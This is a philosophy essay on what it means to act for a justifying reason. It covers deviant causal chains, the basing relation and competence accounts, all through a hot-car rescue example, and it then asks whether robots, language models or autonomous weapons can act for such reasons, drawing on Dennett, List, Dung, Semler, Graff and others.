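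Cunningham's strongest objection is that our reason for acting is often a fact that doesn't explain why we believe it. Billy packs a suitcase because he has a flight tomorrow. He believes this because he remembers booking it, and tomorrow's flight can't have caused him to believe it today. In the same way, a rescuer might break the window because the child will die within the hour if nobody does. Locke can extend his condition to cover beliefs an agent reaches by correctly working out how the fact is connected with something she has seen or remembers.

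Cunningham replies that this would implausibly count Gordon as drinking because the glass contains gin and tonic. But the case for calling this implausible was the argument from luck. By this stage Cunningham has agreed, for the sake of argument, to treat Locke's verdict on Edmund as intuitive and to set aside any doubts about it that don't depend on the knowledge requirement itself. Since Cunningham regards the two cases as alike, the objection about Gordon seems to bring back a doubt that Cunningham had agreed to set aside.

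The dispute affects who is justified. Steinhoff requires a true belief held on good grounds, so the passer-by whose friend lied about the dark-windowed car seems to pass his test. She fails Gardner's if she did not act because of the child. The passer-by in the car park also fails Gardner's test if acting for a fact requires knowing it and people in cases like hers lack knowledge. She would have passed if the prankster had not put dolls in other cars. Anyone who finds it absurd that the dolls matter can keep Gardner's condition and adopt Locke's account of acting for a fact. The passer-by in the car park is then justified, provided that her belief led in the right way to her breaking the window, but the one with the lying friend is not.

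## When a good reason causes an act in the wrong way

People often have several reasons for what they do and act on only some of them. Suppose the passer-by in Rescue knows that a child is overheating in the car, and also that the car belongs to a man who once cheated her. She could break the window for the child's sake or for revenge. In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson asked what makes it true that a person acted for one reason and not another. He pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason.

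Davidson answered that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes her to act. According to Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, the standard view until then was that the reason for which someone acts does not cause the act. Davidson's opponents explained an act by showing what counted in its favour from the agent's point of view. As Hieronymi notes, many considerations can count in favour of an act in this way without playing any role in what happened. Davidson took reasons to be pairs of beliefs and desires, but his answer also suits people who take reasons to be facts. They can say that the child's danger caused the passer-by to swing the hammer through her belief that the child was in danger.

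Ten years later, Davidson showed that causation is not enough. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes his example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His reason for letting go caused him to let go, but he "never chose to loosen his hold".

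The same thing could happen at the car. The passer-by is holding a hammer near the window when she sees the child. She judges correctly that she should break the glass, but before she can swing, the shock makes her arm jerk and the hammer goes through it. The child's danger was a reason to break the window, she knew this, and her knowledge caused the window to break. But she did not break it for that reason, and it is doubtful that she did anything at all. Edwards would presumably treat her like the person whose leg kicks out in a seizure, and call her neither justified nor unjustified. Anyone who agrees with Gardner that a justified agent must act for the justifying reason needs to explain what acting for a reason requires beyond this kind of causal link.

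### Where the link can fail

| Where it fails | Standard example | At the car |
|---|---|---|
| Before the movement | The climber's nerves loosen his grip | Shock makes the passer-by's arm jerk |
| After the movement | A gunman misses his victim, but the shot startles wild pigs, which trample the victim to death | She throws a brick at the window and misses, but it knocks down a branch, which breaks the glass |
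| In how the reason supports the act | A bomb disposer rightly cuts a wire because it is blue, but thinks that cutting a blue wire defuses any bomb | A man breaks the window because a child is inside, but he would do so in any weather |

Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, follows the philosopher John Bishop in calling the climber's case "basic" deviance, because the climber did not act, and the gunman's "nonbasic", because he did shoot at his victim intentionally. Like the gunman, the woman with the brick did act, and she threw it because a child was in danger. On Gardner's view she was justified in throwing it, even though she was lucky that the window broke.

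The start of the action, not the surface of the body, separates the two kinds. Keil borrows a case about a man who injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and he feels better. The causal chain becomes abnormal inside his body, but only after he has acted. An agent can also succeed through a mistake about her target. If the passer-by runs to fetch a hammer, returns to the wrong red car and happens to save a different child, nothing unusual happens between her decision and the broken glass.

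The bomb disposer, whom Blake-Turner calls Geri, acts intentionally, and her reason is a fact that favours her act. But she would have cut the blue wire even if doing so would set off the bomb. Similarly, the man at the car has reason enough to break the window, because a child is alone inside on such a hot day, but he would have broken it on a cool evening too. He is justified under Gardner's earlier formula, because he acts for an undefeated reason. He is not justified under Gardner's later condition, because he would have had no excuse on the cool evening, or under Edwards's, because he has no reasonable grounds for his rule.

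Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan discuss beliefs with this fault, and Blake-Turner extends their argument to action. Acting on a good reason is an achievement, and someone who acts on a reason that just happens to be good falls short of it. To rule out such luck, the act must depend on the fact that the reason is good. Cunningham's proposal about belief suggests a simpler requirement, that the agent not rely on a false belief or a bad rule. This would exclude Geri and the man at the car. Blake-Turner doubts that such additions solve the underlying problem, and compares them with attempts to define knowledge by adding conditions to justified true belief.

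### Good evidence and well-based belief

Epistemologists face the same problem with belief. Imagine a juror who has heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty, but believes he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. She has justification for her belief, but the belief is not justified because she does not base it on the evidence. The missing connection between her belief and the evidence is called the "basing relation". Blake-Turner also uses the term for the connection between an act and the reason for which someone does it.

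Evidence can also cause a belief without the believer basing the belief on it. The sight of a flushed, motionless child is good evidence that the child is overheating. But if the sight made the passer-by faint, and a blow to the head left her convinced that the child was overheating, she would not have based her belief on what she saw. Lord and Sylvan's own example is about bad reasoning. Sam knows that Terry's car is in the driveway, which is good evidence that Terry took the bus to work. But Sam reasons that if Terry took the bus, the car would be in the driveway; the car is there; so Terry took the bus. That form of argument is invalid, and Sam would trust it anywhere, so it is only by luck that he draws the right conclusion from his evidence.

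Kieran Setiya thinks belief is simpler than action. He proposes that believing something on the basis of evidence is just believing it and believing that the evidence supports it, with no causal link between the two. Blake-Turner replies with the case of Chun, who remembers driving a long way yesterday after filling the tank. Today Chun notices that the fuel gauge reads half full and believes this is evidence of the long drive. It seems possible that Chun still believes the drive happened only because of the memory, even if that would be irrational. If so, Davidson's question arises for belief too, and causation is again a natural answer.

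The comparison gives Gardner some support. If the juror's belief is unjustified despite her excellent evidence, it seems consistent to say that someone who breaks the window for revenge is unjustified despite her excellent reason. Robinson could reply that epistemologists recognise two kinds of justification, and that the law might care only whether there was a justification *for* the act. The comparison is weaker for the thief who never notices the child, because the juror heard the evidence. She is more like a thief who sees the child but breaks the glass only to take the bag.

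### Describing the cause more exactly

An obvious repair is to say more about the mental state that causes the act. Replacing beliefs and desires with an intention does not help because, as Keil observes, the climber could lose control of his hands just after forming the intention to let go. Another proposal requires things to happen as the agent planned. This rules out the cases of the wild pigs and the falling branch. But requiring an exact match would be too strict, because almost nothing happens exactly as planned. A striker still scores intentionally if the goalkeeper brushes the ball on its way into the net.

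Adding detail to the plan does not rule out every accident. Di Nucci imagines a gunman who means to kill by hitting the victim in the chest. The bullet hits the chest, but the victim is wearing a protective vest and dies by falling on a knife. We can add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill the victim, but then we can think of another accident and have to add another detail. Eventually the plan contains more than anyone has in mind when pulling a trigger. Di Nucci also describes a shot that goes exactly as planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes over the bullet in mid-air and steers it to the target.

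Myles Brand tried to leave no gap in which nerves could interfere by requiring the mental cause to come immediately before the bodily process. Keil objects that there is normally some gap even when people act intentionally. Markus Schlosser proposed instead that a reason must cause the movement in virtue of its *content*, meaning what the agent believes or intends. He thought that the climber's nerves break this connection because nervousness has no content. Di Nucci answers that the content explains the nerves. The climber was unnerved because he was thinking of dropping a man, and planning a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him. The passer-by's arm jerked because she saw a dying child. The content of her reason therefore matters in both the jerk and an ordinary swing, and Schlosser has to explain how it matters differently in each.

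### Sensitivity and guidance

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop required the movement to be *sensitive* to the agent's intention. If she had intended something slightly different, her movement would have differed to match. This requirement correctly rules out the jerking arm, which would still have jerked towards the nearest window if the passer-by had meant to strike the one furthest from the child.

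Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, argues that sensitivity is not enough. He replaces the climber's nerves with a machine that reads exactly what the climber wants and makes his body do it. If the climber had wanted to grip harder, the machine would have tightened his fingers. Heering denies that the climber acts, because it still seems an accident that he does what he wanted. A different case suggests that sensitivity is not necessary either. Suppose the passer-by has a device in her arm that would have driven the hammer into the nearest window if she had chosen any other. She chooses the nearest window and swings, so the device stays off. The hammer would have hit that window whichever one she chose, but she still broke it to save the child. Heering's general objection is that facts about what *would* have happened need not show how the reason and the act are actually connected.

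The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who rejected the causal theory, proposed in 1978 that a movement is an action if it is under the person's *guidance* as it happens. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. The passer-by has no such control when her arm jerks. Di Nucci, who defends a version of this view, thinks that our reactions to deviant cases all depend on a lack of control. The gunman did not control the pigs, whereas the superhero took control of the bullet.

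The appeal to guidance works less well for acts whose effects we deliberately leave to something else. Suppose a killer *plans* to startle the pigs so that they trample his victim. He cannot steer them, but if they trample the victim to death, he seems to have killed intentionally. Di Nucci replies that people do not intend what they believe they will probably fail to achieve, so someone who hits a hole-in-one the first time she plays golf does not do so intentionally. This reply works if the killer is hoping for a fluke, but not if he knows that this herd always charges at the sound of a shot.

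Guidance also leaves Davidson's original question unanswered. It seems a good account of whether someone is acting, but not of her reason for acting. The passer-by who knows about both the child and the owner's dishonesty may control her hammer perfectly whichever reason she acts for. The same problem arises with Frankfurt's driver. Mele argued that the driver could not be *satisfied* with the car's course unless he had some desire or intention about it, and that we can treat that desire or intention as a cause. Di Nucci answers that the driver might intend only to get home, and let the car coast because that doesn't interfere. But he might also want to save petrol, and we can't tell from his readiness to brake which aim he is coasting for.

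### Exercising a competence

A more promising approach starts from an example by Ernest Sosa. Someone drops a fragile vase, and just as it lands, a demon who hates to see fragile things hit the floor blasts it with a ray strong enough to shatter a dumbbell. The vase was fragile and it shattered when it fell, but in shattering it did not manifest its fragility. Philosophers including Lord and Susanne Mantel explain acting for a reason in a similar way. The reason must cause the act in such a way that the act manifests the agent's ability to respond to reasons. (Edwards's account of justification as apt agency draws on the same idea.)

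In Blake-Turner's version, the act must manifest a disposition to treat the fact as a justifying reason. Someone with this disposition would mention the fact if we asked why she acted, and would stop if she learned that it was false or irrelevant. The passer-by manifests this disposition when she swings her hammer in Rescue. She may also have it when her arm jerks, but the jerk does not manifest it, just as the ray kept the vase from manifesting its fragility.

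Geri reliably treats blueness as a reason to cut wires, so requiring only a disposition does not rule her out. She lacks a *competence*, which is a disposition that brings success across a suitable range of cases, because acting on her disposition would get her killed on the next bomb. The man who breaks car windows in any weather also lacks the competence, because he treats a child's presence as a reason even when it isn't one.

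It is hard to say when an act manifests a competence and when it merely fits one. Imagine a paramedic who has rescued dozens of people from cars. She sees the child and breaks the window with her hammer before she is aware of deciding anything. This may have been skill, or shock may have happened to send her arm in the right direction. To find out whether she exercised her competence, we would want to know whether she struck *because* the child was in danger, but that is the sense of "because" we are trying to define. Blake-Turner raises this worry about circularity and gives some replies. One is to treat manifestation as basic, with no need of a definition. Another is that vases and many other things manifest dispositions, so the problem about action is part of a much more general one. This is progress, but it does not settle whether the paramedic exercised her competence.

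### Building the reason into the act

Another strategy is to deny that the reason and the act are separate things that a cause must connect. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, examines a view that follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that when you do something intentionally, you know what you are doing without observing yourself. On this view, that knowledge is the *formal* cause of the act, which means it makes the movements the kind of act they are. The agent's thought "I am breaking the glass to free the child" makes the movements a rescue. The passer-by whose arm jerks has no such thought about the jerk and discovers it by seeing the broken window, so on this view the jerk is not an intentional act, whatever caused it.

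Paul argues that this view counts too many effects as intended. She adapts Anscombe's example of a gardener pumping poisoned water into a house's supply, and compares two men who make the same movements. One wants to kill the people who live there. The other knows that the water will poison them, but only wants to earn his wages. Both know, without observing themselves, that they are poisoning the household, so the view seems to imply that both intend it. The same problem arises with the thief who *has* seen the child in the car. He knows that by smashing the window to get the bag he is also letting in air. If that knowledge makes helping the child part of what he intends, the view treats him too much like the rescuer, although the child's danger had nothing to do with why he acted.

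Defenders can point out that the two men would answer differently if we asked why they acted. Paul thinks their answers must reflect some further difference in their minds. She proposes that an intention is a commitment to bringing something about. If the household switched to bottled water, the murderous gardener would look for another way to poison them, while the other would collect his wages and go home. The thief would also do nothing more if the broken window turned out not to help the child. But Paul explains these differences by treating the commitment as an ordinary cause of behaviour, so her account faces the climber's problem too. She accepts this and writes that "deviance plagues us all".

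Hieronymi offers a simpler formula. An agent who acts for a reason takes certain considerations to settle whether to act, thereby intends to act, and carries out that intention. She says that the "connections are too tight for deviance". If shock takes over the passer-by's arm, she has not carried out an intention, even if she had just formed one. This is right, but we could tell that without the formula, which does not explain what carrying out an intention involves. Hieronymi admits that the relation between intending and moving remains unexplained, but she defends her formula as a pattern that any fuller theory has to fit, much as any explanation of why someone won a match must explain how she scored more points. Geri also fits the pattern, since she takes the wire's colour to settle whether to cut it and then cuts it. The formula therefore explains how she acts for a reason but not how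 she goes wrong.

### One explanation for the act and its fit

Heering's own proposal concerns explanation. Suppose the power goes out just as lightning strikes. If someone happened to press the emergency switch at that moment, the timing is a coincidence, because one story explains the power cut and another explains why it came when it did. If the lightning caused the power cut, a single explanation covers both. Heering applies this to two facts about an agent:

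- *A*: she did the act.
- *M*: the act matched her reason, meaning that the reason favoured it.

In his view, she responded to the reason if and only if it gives a *unified* explanation of why *A* and *M* are both true, one that we cannot split into separate explanations of each. The climber's wish to be rid of the other man explains *A* because it unnerves the climber, and it explains *M* because letting go would satisfy it. But these two roles are independent and coincide only by luck. The same is true of Sam, whose evidence leads him to his belief through a bad rule and supports that belief in a different way.

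A reason can cause an act because it favours the act and still cause it in the wrong way. The machine that detects the climber's wishes is an example, since it makes him do whatever they favour. Heering therefore requires the explanation to be unified at every level. The machine case fails this requirement because we can still separate the wish's role in triggering the device from its role in making letting go reasonable.

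This explains well what the climber, Sam and Geri have in common. It is harder to apply to another of Heering's cases, in which a climber has lost the use of an arm, and a device in his spine detects his intentions and moves the arm to match. Heering is unsure whether the match is only accidental, because the device is so well integrated with the rest of him. Most people would probably say that he moves his arm. But we can describe his intention as a trigger for the device, just as we can describe anyone's intention as a trigger for nerve signals. Heering's account therefore needs a way to determine when such a description reveals two separate roles, and it relies on the agent's capacity to respond to reasons for this. The account is therefore closely related to the competence view, and the paramedic will be a hard case for both.

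### Doing without a definition

Davidson did not expect anyone to find the missing condition. He thought we could say only that the reason must cause the act "in the right way". If we could state conditions under which beliefs and desires always produced a certain kind of intentional act, we would have a strict law connecting minds with movements, and he argued that there are no such laws. He also doubted that anyone could describe how people decide between conflicting desires without using notions such as evidence or a good reason, which were not among the concepts he started with.

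Keil agrees with Davidson about this, and tries to explain why deviant cases still seem deviant. He compares an intention to a novel. Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Madame Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no answer. Intentions have similar gaps. The gunman never thought about pigs, so nothing in his intention ruled them out, but afterwards he can sincerely say that he didn't mean to do it that way. For Keil, a deviant course of events departs from the agent's intention as she spells it out in hindsight. To decide which surprises make a case deviant, he adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted in the same way if she had known about the complication. The striker would have taken the same shot even if he had known the goalkeeper would touch the ball, so he scored intentionally.

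The test works less well when the agent cares only about the result. If the woman with the brick had known that it would miss and bring down the branch, she would gladly have thrown it the same way. She may say afterwards that she doesn't mind how the window broke. It still seems wrong to say that she broke it intentionally. Keil denies that anyone can intend a result "no matter how", because this would blur the distinction between what we do and what happens to us. That may be right, but then he needs something besides the agent's hindsight to make that distinction.

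The lack of a definition does only limited damage to Gardner's view of justification. We can tell that the rescuer acted for the child's sake and that the woman whose arm jerked did not, and a theory of justification can use that distinction without reducing it to anything simpler. Robinson also needs part of the distinction, because he has to separate an act that the facts might justify from a spasm. But once it is clear that someone has acted, only Gardner has to consider her reason for acting. On Gardner's view, we can't tell whether the paramedic was justified unless we can tell whether she struck out of skill or shock.

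## Can artificial agents act for justifying reasons?

Suppose a robot patrolling a car park on a hot afternoon detects a child slumped in a parked car and breaks the window. On Gardner's view, the act is justified only if the child's danger was the robot's reason for acting. Someone who thinks reasonable belief is enough must still ask whether the robot believes anything. Even Robinson must ask whether it acts, because a falling branch could break the same window and save the child without being justified.

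The robot acts for the reason that the child is in danger only if it represents the danger, treats it as a reason to strike, and strikes because of it in the right way. We can interpret each of these conditions weakly or strongly.

| What the robot must do | On an undemanding reading | On a demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the danger | Some internal state varies with whether a child is overheating | It has a belief, which it can combine with other beliefs and goals and correct in the light of new evidence |
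| Treat the danger as favouring the act | The danger makes it more likely to break the glass | It represents the danger *as a reason*, and can reflect on that reason and reject it |
| Act because of the danger, by the right route | It would have left the window alone if no child had been there | Its act manifests a competence that would also work in unfamiliar cases |

A gadget costing a few pounds could satisfy everything in the middle column. If a heat sensor and a pressure pad in a child seat are wired to a spring-loaded hammer, the hammer will strike when a child is overheating and hardly ever otherwise, but nobody would say it strikes for the child's sake. The requirements in the right-hand column exclude the gadget, but they may also exclude small children. Whether the robot can act for a reason therefore depends on how much more is required than the gadget has.

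### Representing the danger

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it helps us predict and explain what it does. He called this the "intentional stance". List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adapts the idea by treating the success of such explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, rather than as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The test is whether our explanations get worse if we leave out beliefs and goals.

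Leaving out beliefs and wants doesn't make our explanations of the gadget worse, because the wiring explains everything it does. But suppose the robot tries the door handle first, chooses the window furthest from the child, calls an ambulance, and lowers its arm when the mother arrives with the key. A description of its computations would be accurate but enormous, and would miss that these movements all help to get the child out safely. List points out that people can also be described at a low level, in terms of neurons, and that we still explain their votes and promises by what they believe and want.

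A further doubt arises if the robot runs on a large language model, which is trained to predict text. Such a model may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that its words don't reflect stable beliefs. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that an accurate representation of the world helps in predicting text about it, so training for prediction could produce states that function as beliefs as a by-product. Gurnee and Tegmark found something like such a representation when they identified individual "neurons" in language models that encode locations and dates.

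A system can have a map of the world without believing that there is a child in this car. On the account of belief Dung adopts in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a system must be able to combine a piece of information with other information and with different goals, and adjust it when new evidence comes in. In the gadget, the signal from the seat only releases the hammer. The robot's information about the child would also lead it to turn down its siren, and the robot would discard that information if it noticed a plastic seam along the supposed child's neck. Dung thinks it conceivable that some present or near-future systems are this flexible.

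Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, is more sceptical about existing systems, including large language models. Semler argues that they lack mental states, whether we judge them by the intentional stance or by looking for internal representations. List also starts from the intentional stance, so the two disagree largely about how well it explains particular machines. That is partly an empirical question, and Semler's conclusion from January 2025 may not hold for newer systems.

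### From weighing a fact to seeing its force

Suppose the robot does believe that the child is overheating. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whom Dung discusses, thinks that some machines need little more than this to act for reasons. His example is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards and also learns what each action is likely to lead to. A robot that works this way predicts that the child will recover if the robot breaks the glass and die otherwise. It compares the values it assigns to these outcomes and picks the action that leads to the better one. According to Butlin, it acts on facts that favour its action, given its goals.

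Butlin may have explained how a machine can have motivating reasons, by acting on facts that favour its actions given its goals. But whether any of those reasons is also a justifying reason depends on what the goals are. A robot whose only goal was to break glass would meet the same condition if it broke a window because the glass was thin.

Dung thinks that even Butlin's claim about motivating reasons goes too far. Dung divides agency into five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. A system can score high on some and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has little efficacy but may plan and act for reasons as well as anyone. Dung thinks Butlin describes a sophisticated form of goal-directedness, which is not enough for acting for reasons. When the passer-by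 swings her hammer, her brain adjusts her grip by calculating outcomes she never thinks about, and those calculations are not her reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them.

Dung offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether it is necessary. It probably isn't, since young children act for reasons they have never examined.

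Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes a condition between Butlin's and Dung's. Aleks can take a short route home that will injure a bystander, or a longer one that will injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the short route, and be able to change his decision because of it. A machine might do only some of this. For example, a robot might spot every child in a car park but give them no weight in its decisions. Another might give children's lives the right weight but keep mistaking coats for children. For Semler, an agent recognises a fact as a reason if it treats the fact as a reason when evaluating its options.

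Boghossian's worry that a built-in rule could connect anything to anything is especially pressing for machines. If a programmer reversed one sign in the robot's software, a child's danger would now count in favour of locking the doors, and the robot would weigh it as smoothly as before. If seeing the force of a reason were only being disposed to weigh it, the altered robot would see the force of this "reason" too. A person whose dispositions changed this way overnight might at least notice that they clashed with her other beliefs about children.

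This suggests that seeing the force of a reason takes many connected judgments, not just a weight attached to a fact. Semler's further condition, moral understanding, partly meets this requirement. Semler lists abilities taken from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving an explanation in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. A robot with these abilities could explain why the child matters more than the window, and work out what to do about a dog in the car or a child in a locked shed. Language models readily produce explanations of this kind. But a robot could give the explanation and break the window because of something else, and only experiments can show whether the same considerations produce both the explanation and the action.

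### Causes and short cuts

There are always reasons *why* a robot does something. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes structuring causes, which lie in how people programmed the robot, from triggering causes, which lie in its surroundings. The programming explains why a robot breaks windows when it detects trapped children, and the presence of a trapped child explains why it breaks this window now. Both explanations leave open whether the robot acted in the light of the child's danger.

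These causes don't disqualify the robot, since people have them too. The passer-by's upbringing disposes her to help children, and seeing this one prompts her to act. List's account of control supplies part of what is missing. The robot's belief controls the blow if the robot would not have struck without the belief, and would still have struck with it in similar circumstances. The exact electrical state of the robot's processors doesn't control the blow, because the robot would still have struck if that state had been slightly different.

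However, a reliable fault could pass this test. Suppose a wiring error makes the robot's arm jerk forward whenever the robot believes a child is in danger. The belief then makes the required difference, but the case is just like that of the passer-by whose arm jerks from shock, except that the jerk happens every time.

Machines that learn from examples are more likely to take short cuts. If every car with a trapped child in the training footage also had a child seat, the robot might learn to break the windows of cars with child seats, and it would then save a child because of the seat. Or it might recognise children perfectly but have learned only from footage of heatwaves, and so break the same window on a cool evening. It would then resemble Geri, who would cut a blue wire on any bomb.

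A competence has to work across a suitable range of cases. In the doctoral thesis *Decision-makers without Reasons* (Utrecht University, 2026), Graff doubts that AI systems have one that is broad enough. Graff argues that they lack the skill of seeing which features of a situation are morally relevant, which nobody has reduced to rules. We therefore can't trust them to behave well across a wide range of situations, though they may do so in limited domains. Even a seemingly limited domain such as a car park can contain dolls, coats, pranksters and mothers coming back with their keys.

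Graff also argues that neither of the main accounts of motivating reasons allows us to attribute such reasons to AI systems. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) makes a similar case about explainable AI, the methods used to show what led a system to its output. Someone who explains a decision by giving reasons should be able to answer questions about what ought to count, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. An image that highlighted the outline of the child's head might show what influenced the robot, but it would not explain to a car owner why a head should matter more than her window. The article concludes that we should treat such results as causal explanations, because calling them reasons may lead people to rely on the system too much.

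This is a fair warning about opaque systems and the tools for examining them, but it doesn't settle what engineers could build. List thinks the demand for explanations gives engineers a reason to design systems with stable states resembling beliefs and goals. People could then understand the behaviour of these systems much as they understand each other's.

### Weapons that kill for no reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) also hold that morality can't be reduced to rules. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, a well-known case against autonomous weapons, they argue that no programmer could therefore give a machine moral judgment. Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines, and that a machine need not follow a moral rulebook. The reply is more convincing for systems that learn from examples, although what they learn may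 still be wrong.

The other objection that Purves and his co-authors raise would apply even to a weapon that always chose the right target. They compare such a weapon with a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred, and with a sociopath who can't appreciate moral reasons. Many people would be uneasy about sending either to war. Purves and his co-authors argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons either, because it lacks the attitudes that acting for a reason might involve, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of an act. They think this objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons were much better than human soldiers at avoiding mistakes.

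The comparison with the racist soldier is partly misleading because he, like the thief at the car, acts for a bad reason, whereas the weapon is supposed to act for no reason at all. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* bases a reply on this difference. Human soldiers will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reason, so it may be better to send a weapon that can't act for the wrong one.

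If Purves and colleagues are right about machines, the patrol robot is no different from the gadget. Its blow is neither justified nor unjustified, and we should ask only whether the shopping centre was justified in using the robot. But a robot that believed the child's danger favoured breaking the glass would have the attitude they describe, so they need to show that no machine could have such a belief.

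### Whether it has to feel anything

Consciousness is what machines are most often said to lack. A state is conscious, in the relevant sense, if there is something it is like to be in it. Semler argues that an agent can act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without being conscious.

Ordinary beliefs are the easiest case because they need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, and believing this doesn't feel like anything. On a popular view, a desire is whatever works together with beliefs to produce action, so it need not feel like anything either. Moral concepts are harder because they include pain, which we seem to know by feeling it. Semler replies that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when somebody else is hurt. A robot could know that people in pain want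 the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of reasons. Semler answers that people can decide well without such feelings, and that feelings sometimes lead them astray. A paramedic rescuing a child from a hot car for the two-hundredth time may feel little as she breaks the glass, but she still breaks it for the child's sake. Véliz can reply that the paramedic has felt pain at some point in her life. Perhaps we must have felt some pain and pleasure to grasp why suffering matters, even if we need not have suffered everything that other people suffer.

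Semler tries to weaken the link between moral understanding and first-hand experience with examples. Mel has been sad, but that doesn't enable her to understand depression. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. These examples show that moral understanding often goes beyond what we have felt, but not that a being with no feelings could acquire it, since Mel and everyone who worries about octopuses have been hurt themselves. Semler admits that the claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but asks those who think first-hand experience is required to explain what it adds to the knowledge that pain is bad.

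Gudmunsen (2023) gives a different argument in *Artificial Moral Agency*, which is that we can competently tell which beings are moral agents without knowing whether non-human beings are conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. This argument is less persuasive. People could tell gold from brass long before they knew anything about atoms, but a metal must still have the right atoms to be gold.

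Philosophers sometimes imagine a "zombie" that functions exactly like a human being but has no experiences. A zombie passer-by would notice the child, weigh the child's life against the window, break the glass, and explain herself afterwards just as the rescuer does. Anyone who denies that the child's danger was her reason has to say whether she failed to represent the danger, failed to treat it as a reason, or broke the glass because of something else. Withholding admiration from her is easier to understand than denying that she acted for this reason.

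### Goals that come from someone else

Other sceptics worry about where a machine's goals come from. *Machine Intentions* describes their intuition that a Mars rover can only extend its makers' agency, because their design determines its purpose. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa considers software that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient accordingly. The software may learn warning signs that nobody listed, but we can understand its caution only if we know that its designers wanted patients to seek help. Any goals such a system sets itself are sub-goals that serve the ones its designers chose. Popa still thinks that it has some agency.

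On this view, the shopping centre supplied the aim of saving children, and the robot only works out how. But people can act for reasons even when someone else gave them their aims. If the shopping centre had hired a guard and told him to look out for children in hot cars, he could still break the window because a child was in danger. As Popa might point out, living things do also have goals of their own, such as survival, but the guard didn't choose those either.

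Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, leaving the agents free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans, though nothing in the idea of agency requires this. They also describe AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and went on to make new kinds of move. It shows how independent a machine can become in choosing its means, though its designers still gave it the aim of winning.

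An agent's ability to question a goal may matter more than where the goal came from. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that a praiseworthy agent must follow moral rules because it endorses them, not because engineers hardwired them. But an agent that can endorse a rule can also reject it, for example because it notices that the rules are incomplete or contradict each other. A robot that could deserve praise for the rescue could therefore also decide, on reflection, to drive past the child. Gudmunsen similarly holds that designed systems can respond to moral reasons but generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, and thinks artificial evolution is a more promising way to produce agents with both.

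This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to be both reliable and praiseworthy, but it is less of a problem for justification. Many parents would be unable to leave a child in a hot car whatever they concluded about ethics, and the child's danger would still be their reason for breaking the glass.

Graff goes further and questions whether the danger is a reason *for the robot* at all. It would be good if a branch fell and broke the window, but the child's danger gives the branch no reason to fall. Drawing on Wittgenstein, Graff argues that AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", roughly the activities and responses that make talk of reasons meaningful. If Graff is right, the robot can't act for a justifying reason, however well it behaves, because no such reason applies to it.

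It is hard to say how much of human life an agent would have to share. A language model learns from a vast record of people blaming, excusing and persuading each other, and people can argue with it about what it ought to do, but it has never been a child or looked after one. Graff extends the conclusion to any system that may exist in the foreseeable future. That is a bold forecast unless machines are excluded on principle from taking part in human life.

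### Building reasons into the machine

Some researchers try to give machines explicit reasons instead of hoping the machines will learn them in training. Graff's thesis also contains one such design, numeric default logic. It builds on the work of the philosopher John Horty, who models a reason as the premise of a default, a rule that holds unless something defeats it. Graff assigns numbers to propositions as well as defaults, so that a system can add up the reasons on each side.

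A much simplified version for the patrol robot might have two defaults:

- If a child is overheating, break the window (weight 100).
- If the window belongs to someone else, leave it alone (weight 5).

Suppose the camera images give "a child is overheating" a value of 0.7. The case for breaking the window is then 0.7 × 100 = 70, and the case against is 1 × 5 = 5, so the robot breaks it. If the robot notices a plastic seam and the value drops to 0.02, the case for falls to 2, and the robot leaves the window alone. Graff's full system can also represent higher-order reasons, which concern how other reasons should count. Because the system resembles a neural network, it could learn its weights by the same training method. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains that the weighting can come from human input.

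A robot like this would treat the danger as favouring the blow in an unusually clear way, since its software would contain a rule connecting the two. But the rule might be a bad one, because a default rule can just as easily lead from a child's danger to locked doors. Graff hopes only for "functionally moral" systems, which respond to the morally relevant features of a situation in a limited domain without having moral reasons themselves.

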